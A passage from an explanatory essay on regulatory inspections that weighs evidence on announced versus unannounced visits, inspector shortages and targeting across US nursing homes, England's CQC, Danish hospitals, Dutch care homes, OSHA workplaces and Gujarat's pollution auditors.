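The two studies differ on whether homes know the date beforehand. Chen and Dillender quote newspaper reports that homes often do. They also found that temporary discharges and vaccinations peaked earlier than staffing, which would be expected if managers had prepared in advance. But they had reliable dates only for the end of each inspection. Since inspections last several days, an increase a few days before the end may have begun after the inspectors arrived. Gandhi and colleagues obtained the start dates through a freedom of information request and found that staffing rose sharply when the inspectors arrived, with no increase in the days before. They also found that homes had more deficiencies when an inspection came earlier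 than usual, which suggests that early visits surprise them.

However, a CMS official told Chen and Dillender that recorded start dates can be wrong because inspections sometimes begin later than planned. If so, a rise in staffing just before the real start could look like a rise during the inspection. Overall, the evidence suggests that most homes know roughly when to expect inspectors but not the day, though it doesn't rule out occasional tip-offs. All these inspections were unannounced, so we can't tell from them how much more the homes would prepare if they had official notice. Researchers who directly compared announced and unannounced visits, in Danish hospitals and Dutch nursing homes, found that surprise made little difference.

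### Do the ratings still put homes in the right order?

If every home improved by the same amount for the inspection, ratings would be too generous but would still rank homes correctly. The ranking could be wrong if bad homes improved more than good ones. This may be happening, since Chen and Dillender found that homes with poor past ratings added more staff during inspections.

The researchers tested whether going to a better-rated home reduced residents' risk of death. Healthier people may choose better-rated homes, so the researchers compared people by where they lived. People tend to choose a home nearby, and whether the nearest home has a good rating is largely luck. They compared people in the same county and year who lived closer to a home with an above-average inspection rating with people who lived closer to one with a below-average rating. The two groups had the same predicted risk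 of death. Across 5.6 million cases, going to a home in the better-rated half reduced the risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%.

So the ratings are informative, even though inspectors see homes at their best. The relationship was stronger among homes that added fewer staff for the inspection, which suggests that the extra staffing makes the ratings less informative.

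Ratings are less help to a family choosing between two particular homes. They explain only about 10% of the variation in how homes affect mortality, a correlation of about 0.32. If both ratings and effects on mortality followed a bell curve, the better-rated of two randomly chosen homes would have the lower mortality effect about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ratings also reflect things other than survival, such as food and dignity, so mortality is not a complete test of them. But the result is a reason not to use a rating to decide that a home needs little further checking.

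Chen and Dillender also studied the effects of citing homes for 14 kinds of deficiency. Some citations led to lasting improvements in the care they covered. Citations with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect, and citing one home did little to change neighbouring homes.

### What state inspectors miss

The best direct evidence on missed violations still comes from the federal re-inspections, and it is old. GAO reported that about 15% of the re-inspections made in fiscal years 2002 to 2007 found at least one serious deficiency that the state had missed. The yearly share varied between 11.1% and 17.5%, with no clear trend. It was 12.3% in 2008, the last year in GAO's update.

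The rate varied widely between states. In nine states, at least a quarter of the federal checks up to 2007 found a serious deficiency that the state had missed, while in seven states none did. Some of this variation may be chance, as South Dakota's rate up to 2008, the highest of any state, was based on five missed deficiencies in 14 checks. State teams also sometimes found a problem but graded it as less serious than it was. Including these cases raised the national rate by only about one percentage point.

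Federal inspectors had also accompanied state teams on more than 4,000 visits. They saw weaknesses in how state inspectors investigated problems and in how they combined their evidence to decide whether to cite the home. Six of the nine worst states scored below average on both skills. Better training could help, but some inspectors may have seen a problem and decided that citing it wasn't worth the trouble. In a 2009 report, GAO found that over 40% of inspectors in four states thought the process for settling disputes favoured the home's operators over its residents. The heads of seven state agencies said that pressure from the industry or legislators may have compromised inspections.

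A rate from 2008 is a poor guide to 2026, because states have since adopted a new inspection procedure and many have lost experienced inspectors. Later research has measured related things, such as temporary compliance and the falls that homes fail to report, but these can't replace a count of what inspectors overlook. The contents of CMS's guidance for fiscal year 2026 indicate that it still uses federal re-inspections to grade states on how well they identify deficiencies, so the data for an updated figure should exist.

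The federal checks will provide little evidence of what state inspectors miss. CMS's *Guidance for Federal Monitoring Surveys (FMS)* (2026) requires 695 federal checks on health inspections in fiscal year 2026. CMS reduced the base used to calculate this number by about 10% because the government shutdown of October and November 2025 kept federal inspectors from travelling. Only 180 of the checks have to be re-inspections. In the rest, federal inspectors may accompany and advise the state team, which is useful for training but can't show what the team would have missed without them.

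The required number of re-inspections is only two in most states and no more than ten in any state. If a state misses a serious deficiency in 15% of its inspections and CMS checks two at random, there is a 72% chance that neither check would reveal a miss. With ten checks, the chance is still about 20%. In practice, CMS tells its staff to give priority to homes with a bad history, complaints or media attention, so the checks aren't a random sample. Federal teams may also now come up to 60 days after the state team, when it is harder to tell whether a problem was already there.

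### Too few inspectors

States have struggled for years to fill inspectors' jobs. In 2023 the majority staff of the US Senate's aging committee reported that around 30 states had at least a fifth of these posts vacant. At least 25 states told auditors that they pay outside companies to provide inspectors. The auditors' report, HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States’ Use of Contract Surveyors* (2026), examined the 14 of these states with the most nursing-home residents. All 14 had gaps in their policies for ensuring that contract inspectors met federal requirements. Their contracts generally specified qualifications, licences or background checks, but the states relied on the companies to verify these instead of checking themselves.

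CMS could not easily tell which inspections contractors had carried out. It told the auditors that overseeing the states' contractors was not its responsibility and that it lacked the staff to do so, though it accepted their recommendations. CMS also uses some of the same companies for its own re-inspections, so a company could be asked to check its own work or that of an important customer. HHS OIG checked all 167 re-inspections from fiscal year 2023 for cases in which the same person had done both inspections, and did not report any. But a company can have a conflict of interest even if it sends different people.

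Contract inspectors may still be better than none. HHS OIG found no evidence that they miss more deficiencies than state employees do, but it could hardly have found any, because CMS doesn't record which inspectors are contractors. CMS could first record this, as the auditors recommended, and then compare how many deficiencies each group finds in similar homes.

The underlying problem is a lack of money. The federal budget for inspecting health facilities of all kinds stayed at about $397 million a year from 2019 to 2022 and rose to $407 million in 2023, not counting about $100 million in emergency funds during the pandemic. The budget has to cover more than 67,000 facilities (Becker's Hospital Review, *CMS budget proposal would shift nursing facility oversight*), so $407 million comes to about $6,000 for each.

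### Shorter inspections for the better homes

On 8 September 2026, CMS introduced a shorter inspection for homes it considers lower-risk. According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians who work in long-term care, a smaller team still covers every required area, but does less in each, samples fewer residents and takes about half the time. About 12% of homes qualify at first. To qualify, a home needs five stars overall, at least three stars for staffing, and an inspection record at least as good as its state's median. It must also have had no citation for serious harm in the last cycle and no change of owner since its last inspection. The 15-month limit still applies, and a state can carry out a full inspection instead if it has concerns.

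CMS (2026) argues that states should spend their limited time where residents face the most danger. It points out that the inspection budget has been flat since 2015, while PALTmed reports that the workload from complaints has grown by more than 20%. CMS also expects homes to improve their staffing to qualify, because it marks qualifying homes with an icon on its public website. LeadingAge (2026), which represents non-profit providers, called the decision "a significant win" for residents and regulators as well as for its members.

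LTCCC (2026), a group that campaigns for nursing-home residents, wants CMS to withdraw the policy. It objects that inspectors already miss or understate too many violations, so a clean record may only mean a lenient inspection. A home can also get worse quickly after a change of manager or a cut in staff, long before its rating falls. LTCCC would prefer states to use data they already have, such as payroll records and hospital admissions, to target full inspections better. The group also considers the gold trophy icon misleading because it goes to homes that inspectors have examined less closely.

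Halving the length of 12% of inspections saves 6% of inspection time, if qualifying homes would otherwise take as long to inspect as the average home. Smaller teams would raise the saving somewhat, but it would stay below 12% even if the shorter inspections needed almost no staff. The saving helps with overdue inspections but won't make up for a budget that has been flat for a decade.

The policy's safety depends on how well CMS picks the homes. Chen and Dillender's results offer some support, since better-rated homes have lower mortality on average. But ratings explain so little of the variation that some dangerous homes will surely qualify, even with the additional criteria. Starting in 2023, CMS tried the shorter inspection in more than 100 homes in 22 states and reported findings comparable to those of the full inspection. A trial of this size can show that the shorter inspection catches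 common problems, but it is too small to provide much assurance about rare ones. If five in 100 such homes had a serious deficiency and the shorter inspection found only three of the five, the difference could easily be mistaken for chance.

CMS could settle the question over time by directing some federal re-inspections to qualifying homes. But its current instructions give priority to homes with signs of trouble, which qualifying homes by definition mostly lack.

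### England: ratings without visits

In England, CQC inspections fell from almost 15,800 in 2019 to 6,700 in 2023, a drop of 58%. These figures cover hospitals, doctors' surgeries and home-care agencies as well as care homes. By March 2026, 5,429 of the country's 13,475 care homes, or 40%, had gone five years without a full inspection. American rules would have required at least four inspections of each home in that time.

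The decline began in March 2020, when the CQC suspended routine inspections because of the pandemic. Afterwards it inspected mainly places where it had reason to suspect a problem. For the rest, it relied on what others reported and on phone or video calls with managers. Care homes have to notify the CQC of deaths, serious injuries and allegations of abuse. Residents, relatives and staff can complain to it, and councils pass on their concerns. From 2021 the CQC reviewed this information regularly. If nothing worrying turned up, it left the old rating in place and posted a note on the home's web page saying it had found no evidence that it needed to inspect or reconsider the rating.

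This approach makes some sense, because a regulator that can't visit every home should go where the warnings are, and relatives and care workers see a home far more often than inspectors do. But much of the information comes from the home itself. Managers who don't report allegations of abuse, like those at Orchard House, make their home look safer. A home whose residents have dementia and few visitors can also look safer than it is, because few people will complain however bad it gets. "No evidence of a problem" can mean that the regulator looked and found nothing or that nobody told it anything, and a family reading the web page couldn't tell which.

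The government asked Penny Dash, a doctor and senior health-service figure, to review the CQC in 2024. She found that the regulator had lost much of its ability to do its job. About one in five of the services it could inspect had never been rated, and the average rating was nearly four years old. A reorganisation had moved inspectors away from the kinds of service they knew, and Dash heard of a care-home inspector who had never met a person with dementia. New computer systems had slowed the work. The CQC had also introduced a single method for assessing every kind of service, which providers and inspectors found hard to understand.

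The CQC's method of calculating some ratings was an even more basic fault. It sometimes inspected only part of a service and combined the new scores with results from earlier inspections, which could be several years old. The rating then carried a recent date although some of its evidence was outdated. A five-year-old rating with its true date would have been less misleading. In July 2024, after Dash's interim report, the health secretary, Wes Streeting, said the CQC was not fit for purpose.

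The CQC has since begun to rebuild specialist teams for each kind of service and to revise its method. It also set a target of 9,000 assessments by September 2026, again across all services. At its 2019 pace it would have completed these in about seven months, so even if it meets the target it will be doing far less than it used to. To fully inspect each of the 13,475 care homes in the March 2026 figures once every three years, the CQC would need to complete about 4,500 care-home inspections a year. At that rate, the homes that had already waited five years would take more than a year to inspect.

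Unpredictable timing can't make up for visits this rare. A home that expects an inspection once in five years has about a 0.4% chance of being inspected in any given week, compared with 1.9% for an American home under a fully random timetable. Gandhi and colleagues' estimate of lives saved doesn't transfer to England, because care homes there take fewer people straight from hospital and face different penalties. But their results suggest that homes make less effort when they don't expect an inspection, and thousands of English managers have had good reason not to expect one.

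The CQC could estimate the share of the 5,429 homes that no longer deserve their rating, to within about five or six percentage points, by fully inspecting only 300 of them chosen at random.

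## Danish hospitals and Dutch nursing homes: where surprise made little difference

Matthew Makofske had to search restaurant records for accidents of scheduling to compare inspections with and without warning. Denmark made the same comparison through an experiment in hospitals. Since 2010, the Danish Institute for Quality and Accreditation in Healthcare (IKAS) had inspected every public hospital on a three-year cycle, always by appointment. Doctors complained that preparing for visits took time away from patients, and critics said that inspectors saw an "arranged reality". IKAS had to decide whether to stop giving notice in the next version of its programme, planned for 2016, so it paid for a trial.

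### A randomised trial in 23 hospitals

IKAS invited all 30 public hospitals, and 23 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 12 to an unannounced inspection and 11 to an announced one (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, 2017). Every hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the inspectors. Such a meeting normally comes straight after an inspection, so every hospital thought it knew when the inspectors would arrive. The inspectors came to the 11 announced hospitals on the two days before the meeting, and to the 12 unannounced ones about three months early. Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues explain in *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (2015) that without this deception, the 12 hospitals might have prepared for a surprise inspection.

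Nine inspectors worked in changing pairs of one doctor and one nurse, and nobody inspected a hospital in their own region. They scored each department on 113 indicators. Four of these concerned written guidelines, and 102 concerned whether staff followed them, for example when identifying patients or giving medicines. The other seven covered how the hospital monitored its results and acted on them. The researchers counted anything below the top score, "consistent implementation", as non-compliance.

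Across 16,202 ratings, inspectors found non-compliance in 4.0% at unannounced visits and 3.5% at announced ones. Adjusted for the mix of indicators, the difference was 0.6 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 2.5 points more non-compliance at unannounced visits to 1.3 points less. Failing any of eight standards critical to patient safety could change a hospital's accreditation. Every hospital got full marks on two of these, including the treatment of cardiac arrest. On the other six, non-compliance was 2.6% at unannounced visits and 1.9% at announced ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

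Ehlers and colleagues' conclusion that unannounced inspections were no more effective is stronger than their data allow. An extra 0.6 points on a base of 3.5% means surprise visits found about 17% more non-compliance, close to the 21% more demerits in Las Vegas and above the 8% more violations in Los Angeles. The upper end of the interval would mean about 70% more. The trial therefore makes it very unlikely that surprise doubles what inspectors find, but its results are consistent with both an effect like those in the restaurants and no effect.

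The trouble is that the 16,202 ratings came from only 23 hospitals. If nurses on one ward check patients' wristbands, those on the next ward probably do too, so 700 ratings from one hospital contain less information than 700 ratings from different hospitals. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent ratings the data are worth:

independent ratings = all ratings ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

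Here *m* is the number of ratings per hospital, about 700, and *ρ* measures how alike the ratings within a hospital are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). The researchers planned for a *ρ* of 0.01, which makes the 16,202 ratings equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. They calculated that the trial would have a 98% chance of detecting a rise in non-compliance from 5% to 10%.

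From the trial data, Ehlers and colleagues calculated a *ρ* of 0.11. In the same formula, that value would leave only about 200 independent ratings and cut the chance of detecting that rise to roughly 27%. But the published confidence interval is too narrow for a *ρ* of 0.11 and fits one of about 0.014. The two figures are compatible if the 0.11 came from a logistic model, which measures similarity on a different scale. In that case the trial was about as good at detecting a doubling as planned, but still poor at detecting anything smaller. If surprise visits in Denmark really found 21% more, a trial with this margin of error would detect the difference only a little over one time in ten.

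The hospitals that knew the date also had little reason to prepare, because IKAS had promised that the results would stay private and would not affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues had heard rumours that some managers ignored the date, but could not confirm them. Simonsen and colleagues add that managers may not have believed the date, or may have used the visit to see how their staff would cope without preparation. The 12 hospitals that got a surprise visit were expecting inspectors only three months later, and some may already have begun to prepare. All of this would reduce the difference between the groups.

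Simonsen and colleagues describe an earlier Australian test that did find a difference. Organisations that got two days' notice received worse ratings than at their previous inspection, when they had much longer to prepare. The difference was only just statistically significant. Australia ran a further trial in 2017 and now requires short-notice inspections for all its hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*.

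### The same Dutch nursing homes, inspected twice

The Dutch coalition agreement of 2010 called for unannounced inspections so that inspectors would see more of what happened on the wards. Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, looked for evidence that unannounced visits would help and found only three relevant articles. They then compared unannounced inspections of nursing homes with announced inspections of the same homes a few weeks later, according to Pot, Kok and colleagues (2023), in *Regulation of long-term care for older persons*.

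The unannounced inspections did not reveal more risks, or different ones, but they gave inspectors a better view of the care residents received. Announced inspections were better for judging how a home was organised and whether it had what it needed to provide good care. This may be because a manager who knows the date can set aside time and have the staffing plans ready, while an inspector who arrives unannounced at lunchtime sees how staff feed residents.

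Because the surprise visit always came first, the comparison also mixes the effect of notice with everything else that changed between the visits. Dutch homes that fall short must write an improvement plan and improve their care (Tuijn, 2014), so some faults may have been fixed by the second visit whether or not the home knew the date. That would make the surprise visit look more productive. But inspectors who already knew a home could go straight to its weak points the second time, which would favour the announced visit. These two effects could cancel out. Suppose a home has 10 risks and the inspectors notice 6 on the first visit. If the home then removes 2, and the inspectors, who now know the building, notice 75% of the remaining 8, they will again count 6.

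Klerks and colleagues could have dealt with this by giving a random half of the homes the announced visit first. Repairs and familiarity would then have affected both kinds of visit equally on average.

In 2011 and 2012 the Dutch inspectorate also tried covert visits, hiring a firm to send mystery shoppers, whom it called mystery guests, to 22 institutions for older people. Inspectors hoped to learn how well the homes responded to residents' needs, but they could make little use of the guests' reports. *Dichterbij de dagelijkse praktijk*, an evaluation of the project (Paul and Adams, 2013), found that the reports contained relevant information but that their style often obscured it. It concluded that the guests should have had clearer instructions on method and reporting.

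Unannounced inspections may be worthwhile even where they find nothing extra, because homes and hospitals spend less time preparing. Klerks and colleagues found evidence that they reduced the burden on nursing homes, and the Danish inspectors reported no more inconvenience from them than from announced ones. The Dutch inspectorate now generally arrives unannounced, though it tells the sector beforehand which themes it will inspect, according to *Publication of inspection frameworks*.

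### Fewer deaths while inspectors are in the hospital

Even inspectors who arrive without warning may not see an ordinary day, as the extra staffing in American nursing homes showed. Judging by hospital records, this seems to be true of hospitals too. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, inspects each one without warning every 18 to 36 months. Its teams watch staff at work and check practices such as hand-washing and the handling of medicines. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation.

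*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covers Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Within 30 days, 7.03% of patients admitted in an inspection week had died, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Adjusting for patient differences narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or one fewer death in about 830 admissions. Over the 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks, that is about 290 fewer deaths, with a confidence interval from about 25 to 540. In major teaching hospitals, mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93% during inspection weeks.

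The timing of Joint Commission inspections doesn't affect when people fall ill, and patients admitted in inspection weeks were much like those admitted in other weeks. The researchers also drew 1,000 random sets of inspection dates, and the fall in mortality was larger for the real dates than for 99.5% of the random sets. So chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the effect is small.

These figures cannot show that surprise helps inspectors detect more, because every inspection in the study was unannounced. The death counts come from Medicare's data, not the inspectors' reports, so more observant inspectors would not have changed them. The care itself must have changed. Barnett and colleagues found that mortality returned to its earlier level when the inspectors left. If hospitals had fixed faults that inspectors pointed out, the improvement should have lasted. In Miller's *Under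 Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School report, Michael Barnett compared the temporary improvement to drivers slowing down when they see a police car.

Nobody knows which changes in care mattered. The rate of *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals, did not differ significantly in inspection weeks, and neither did the study's other safety measures. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses were generally more alert. If so, even a surprise inspector sees staff being more careful than usual.

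### Why restaurants might be different

Surprise may have mattered more in restaurants because kitchens have more faults that staff can fix overnight. Finnish records allow a rough test of this. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* (Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén, 2022) compared 828 unannounced with 2,929 announced routine inspections of meat, fish and dairy plants. About 16% of the unannounced inspections and 7% of the announced ones ended in one of the two lowest grades, which are given when a fault endangers food safety or misleads consumers. The table shows how much more common those grades were for particular items when inspections were unannounced.

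| Item inspected | Low grades at surprise visits, compared with announced visits |
|---|---|
| Hygiene in food storage | 9.2 times as common |
| Clean work clothes | 7.8 times |
| Cleanliness and order of rooms | 4.5 times |
| Maintenance of buildings | 3.1 times |
| The plant's own laboratory tests | 2.2 times |

The pattern makes sense, since staff can tidy a storeroom the evening before an announced visit, while a neglected building or a gap in months of testing is harder to hide. But some of these ratios rest on very few cases, such as the one for work clothes, which comes from about five low grades at surprise visits and two at announced ones. And if notice were the whole explanation, grades for building maintenance should hardly differ between the two kinds of visit. Inspectors probably chose to surprise plants they already had doubts about. If that accounts for a ratio of about 3 in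 every category, notice itself would still make low grades for storage hygiene about a third as common.

How quickly a fault can be fixed does not fully explain the Danish result, however. A nurse can check every patient's identity for two days as easily as a packer can put on a clean coat, and the trial found no clear difference on that either. Of the Danish inspectors' 113 indicators, 102 concerned practice, so the result cannot be explained mainly by paperwork, which would have looked much the same on any day. Paperwork is a better explanation for the Dutch result. According to Paul and Adams, inspectors there concentrated on care plans, the safe handling of medicines, and whether a home had enough skilled staff. A home cannot do much about a staff shortage in a few weeks, so the list of risks may stay the same even when inspectors see better care on the day.

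The low stakes and the small number of hospitals probably explain more of the Danish result, but the length of the visit may matter too. A restaurant inspector can open the fridge within minutes of arriving, while the Danish inspectors spent two days on the wards, which gave staff time to correct many problems after the inspectors arrived. Kosola and colleagues cite a study of food businesses in which a day's notice improved grades but an hour's did not, although 84 minutes' warning made some difference in Las Vegas.

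Surprise should therefore matter when staff have a reason to hide a fault, when the inspector will look at it, and when

*a* < *r* < *a* + *n*

where *r* is the time staff need to correct the fault, *a* is the time between the inspector's arrival and the moment the inspector reaches it, and *n* is the notice an announced inspection would give. Take a fridge that needs two hours to cool down. An inspector who reaches it after 20 minutes will find it warm on a surprise visit and cold after a day's notice. An infestation of mice takes longer than a day to clear, so the inspector finds it either way. A nurse who sees the inspector coming can wash her hands in seconds, and the inspector misses the lapse with or without notice. The value of surprise also drains away during a visit as *a* grows, so inspectors who come unannounced should start with whatever staff could put right within the hour.

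## Workplaces and factories: few inspectors, and reports paid for by the inspected

Workplace inspectors in the United States also arrive without notice. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a person who warns an employer of an inspection without permission can go to prison for up to six months. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces the Act, allows notice only in special cases, such as when an employer has to remove an immediate danger.

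OSHA usually inspects a workplace because a worker has complained, an accident has killed or badly hurt somebody, or the agency has put the workplace on a list of dangerous ones. In fiscal year 2024 OSHA made 17,170 planned inspections, about as many as in response to complaints and other events, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026).

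### How many inspectors there are

Like the states that inspect nursing homes, OSHA is short of staff. Gaulin's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* reports an April 2026 count by the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, of 618 federal inspectors and 1,033 state ones for 12 million workplaces. With that many inspectors, federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit every workplace it is responsible for once. The Labor Department's inspector general gives higher numbers, which fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026).

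The counts of 736 and 618 probably differ mostly because they are from different dates. The AFL-CIO used enforcement data for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, according to Safety+Health's *AFL-CIO and OSHA Commemorate Workers Memorial Day* (2026). OSHA's own data show that it lost more than 180 inspectors in the year to September 2025. If it started that year with about 800, which is between the inspector general's two figures, it would have finished with about 620. The two counts may also treat trainees or supervisors differently. Other published figures include state inspectors. Bloomberg Law's figure of one inspector for every 84,000 workers fits the combined total of 1,651 but not the federal staff alone.

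The 191-year figure is an average over all workplaces, including offices and small shops that inspectors have little reason to visit. If a team covers 1,000 workplaces and can make five visits a year, the average gap between visits is 200 years, whichever workplaces it chooses. But if it visits only the 10 most dangerous, each of those gets a visit every two years and the other 990 never get one.

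OSHA's lists worked much like this. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, describe a programme that ran from 1999 to 2014. Each year OSHA asked 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in dangerous industries, nearly all with at least 40 employees, how many injuries they'd had. It put the 3,500 or so with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. If a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its primary list, software randomly picked as many as the office could handle. Employers learned that they were on a list only when the inspector turned up.

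Between 2001 and 2010, OSHA assigned about 61% of the workplaces on its primary lists to inspection. Of the workplaces in the study that lotteries selected for inspection, inspectors had visited 73% by the end of the following year. A workplace on the primary list therefore had roughly a 45% chance of inspection within two years, while the 191-year average implies about 1%. That chance may be lower now that OSHA has fewer inspectors, but a dangerous factory is still far more likely to be inspected than the average suggests, and a quiet office is less likely to be.

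### When employers count their own injuries

OSHA built these lists from employers' own reports, so an employer could stay off them by recording fewer injuries. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that obey the rules and misses dangerous ones that report inaccurately or have been lucky so far.

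In his testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) describes what happened after OSHA imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants in the late 1980s for keeping poor injury records. The injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. The increase probably came from more complete reporting rather than more injuries.

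Some injuries go unrecorded because workers don't tell their employers about them. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that young workers, and those in states with less generous compensation, are less likely to report an injury. Employers report amputations quite accurately but often miss harms that develop slowly, such as carpal tunnel syndrome or hearing loss. The AFL-CIO puts the true number of work-related injuries and illnesses in private industry at 5 to 7.5 million a year, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*.

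To catch misreporting, OSHA compared a random sample of survey answers with the employers' own injury logs. These audits found little misreporting, but they could not catch an injury that the employer had also left out of the log. A better test was a Minnesota state study that compared survey answers for 2003 with claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for medical care and lost wages. The answers differed from the claims but were not systematically lower. OSHA also added to its inspection lists some workplaces that had not answered the survey or had reported very low injury rates, to check whether they were hiding injuries.

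### Random inspections in California

A simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces can't show whether inspections improve safety. Inspectors often come after an accident, so inspected workplaces look more dangerous. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone visits, which can make a useless inspection look effective.

California's inspections avoided both problems, because its state agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), the study behind Levine's testimony, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency had not chosen, pairing workplaces of similar size in the same industry and region. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period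 studied.

This is very different from the nursing homes that added staff for an inspection and went back to normal the day after. A likely reason is that many workplace hazards can be fixed permanently. A guard fitted to a saw costs nothing to leave in place, whereas a nursing home has to pay for an extra nurse every day.

The researchers had to make sure that inspections had reduced injuries and not just reports of them. They counted workers' compensation claims, since an inspection gives nobody a new reason to file a claim or hold one back. Employers' injury logs would have been a poor measure, because inspectors often find gaps in them and order the employer to keep fuller records, which would make injuries seem to rise after an inspection.

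In California, the total cost of claims fell by much more than their number, so hidden minor injuries are unlikely to explain the improvement, though this is a rough test. An employer who wanted to look safer could more easily talk a worker out of claiming for a sprain than for a broken leg, and hiding small claims reduces the number of claims more than their total cost. For example, if a firm with nine claims of $1,000 and one of $20,000 suppressed one of the small claims, the number would fall by 10% but the total cost by only about 3%.

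The study falls a little short of the randomised controlled trial Levine called it. The researchers knew which workplaces the agency had drawn but not the full list it had drawn them from, so they had to find similar workplaces for comparison themselves. The Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence "moderate" when it reviewed the study. It also noted that injuries at the two groups of workplaces had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes the comparison more believable.

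Levine estimated that each inspection saved about $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. An earlier summary by Harvard gave $355,000, and he attributes his lower number to newer estimates of injury costs. Both figures are generous because he assumed all costs fell by 26%. If costs fell only by the same percentage as the number of injuries, the saving would be about $86,000. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* puts the cost of a federal inspection at $3,400, so even the lower saving is about 25 times the cost. These estimates exclude what employers spent on removing hazards, but the researchers found no sign that inspections hurt firms' sales, employment or chances of survival.

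The study also leaves out deterrence at workplaces that never got a visit, so it may understate what California's inspections achieved as a whole.

### Preventing more injuries with the same staff

The same three researchers used OSHA's lotteries to repeat the test across the states that the federal agency inspects itself. Johnson and colleagues found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. They counted an injury as serious if it kept the worker away from work for at least a day.

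The evidence for that 9% is weaker than its closeness to the California result suggests. The researchers had published their analysis plan in advance, and under that plan an actual inspection led to a fall of 4%, according to Arnold Ventures, which funded the study. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. The 4% is probably too low, because 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway. A simple correction for this raises the estimate to about 5%, so most of the gap between 4% and 9% must come from other changes in the analysis.

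Employers reported these injury figures themselves, and inspections can affect what they record. OSHA had at some point cited about 7% of the workplaces assigned to inspection for bad records, compared with 4% of the others. If the citations led to fuller records, the study would understate the benefit of inspections. But employers hoping to avoid another visit might record fewer injuries, which would make the study overstate it. Johnson and colleagues concentrated on serious injuries partly because these are harder to leave out.

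The researchers then asked whether OSHA had sent its inspectors to the right places. They trained a machine-learning program on half of the workplaces in the lotteries, using facts such as each one's size, industry and past injuries, to learn which kinds of workplace improved most after an inspection. The program then ranked the other half. Since a lottery had decided which of these were inspected, the researchers could compare later injuries at the highest-ranked workplaces that were inspected with those at the highest-ranked workplaces that were not. They repeated this with 250 different random halves.

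OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces with the largest predicted improvement. The simpler rule of inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. Over ten years, this would have spared up to 16,000 workers an injury, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers' article in The Regulatory Review. They estimate that a serious injury costs about $53,500, which puts the total savings at roughly $850 million.

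Some of the gain probably has little to do with machine learning. OSHA ranked workplaces by their injury rate, the number of injuries per 100 workers, while the alternative rules used the number of injuries. A plant with 50 workers and a rate of 16 has 8 injuries a year, and a plant with 1,000 workers and a rate of 8 has 80. If an inspection prevents a tenth of injuries at either plant, a visit to the larger one prevents ten times as many, even though its workers are safer. A regulator might still decide to put the workers at greatest risk first.

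Switching to the new rules could also change how employers behave. Those who worked out that they ranked low would have less reason to fear an inspection, and those who hid injuries would rank lower. The program also depended on the lotteries. If OSHA used the program to choose every inspection, it would soon have no fair comparison for checking whether the predictions still held, so it would need to keep choosing some inspections at random.

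OSHA's current head, David Keeling, wants to hire inspectors and use prediction more, but also to cooperate more with employers. Under OSHA's Voluntary Protection Program, companies can have an on-site evaluation and then avoid inspections. OSHA points to participants' low injury rates, but as Levine told Congress, this proves little, because a company needs a low rate to join and to stay in. Factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have much more control over who checks them than companies in the programme do.

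### Auditors paid by the factories they audit

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court decided that government inspections were failing to control pollution and ordered the most polluting plants to have a yearly audit as well. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and sends a report to the state regulator. The safeguards are strict on paper. The regulator can strike off an auditor who files false reports, and no audit firm may work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

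However, a plant that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire someone else, so auditors known to be lenient will get more work. The plants in the study paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

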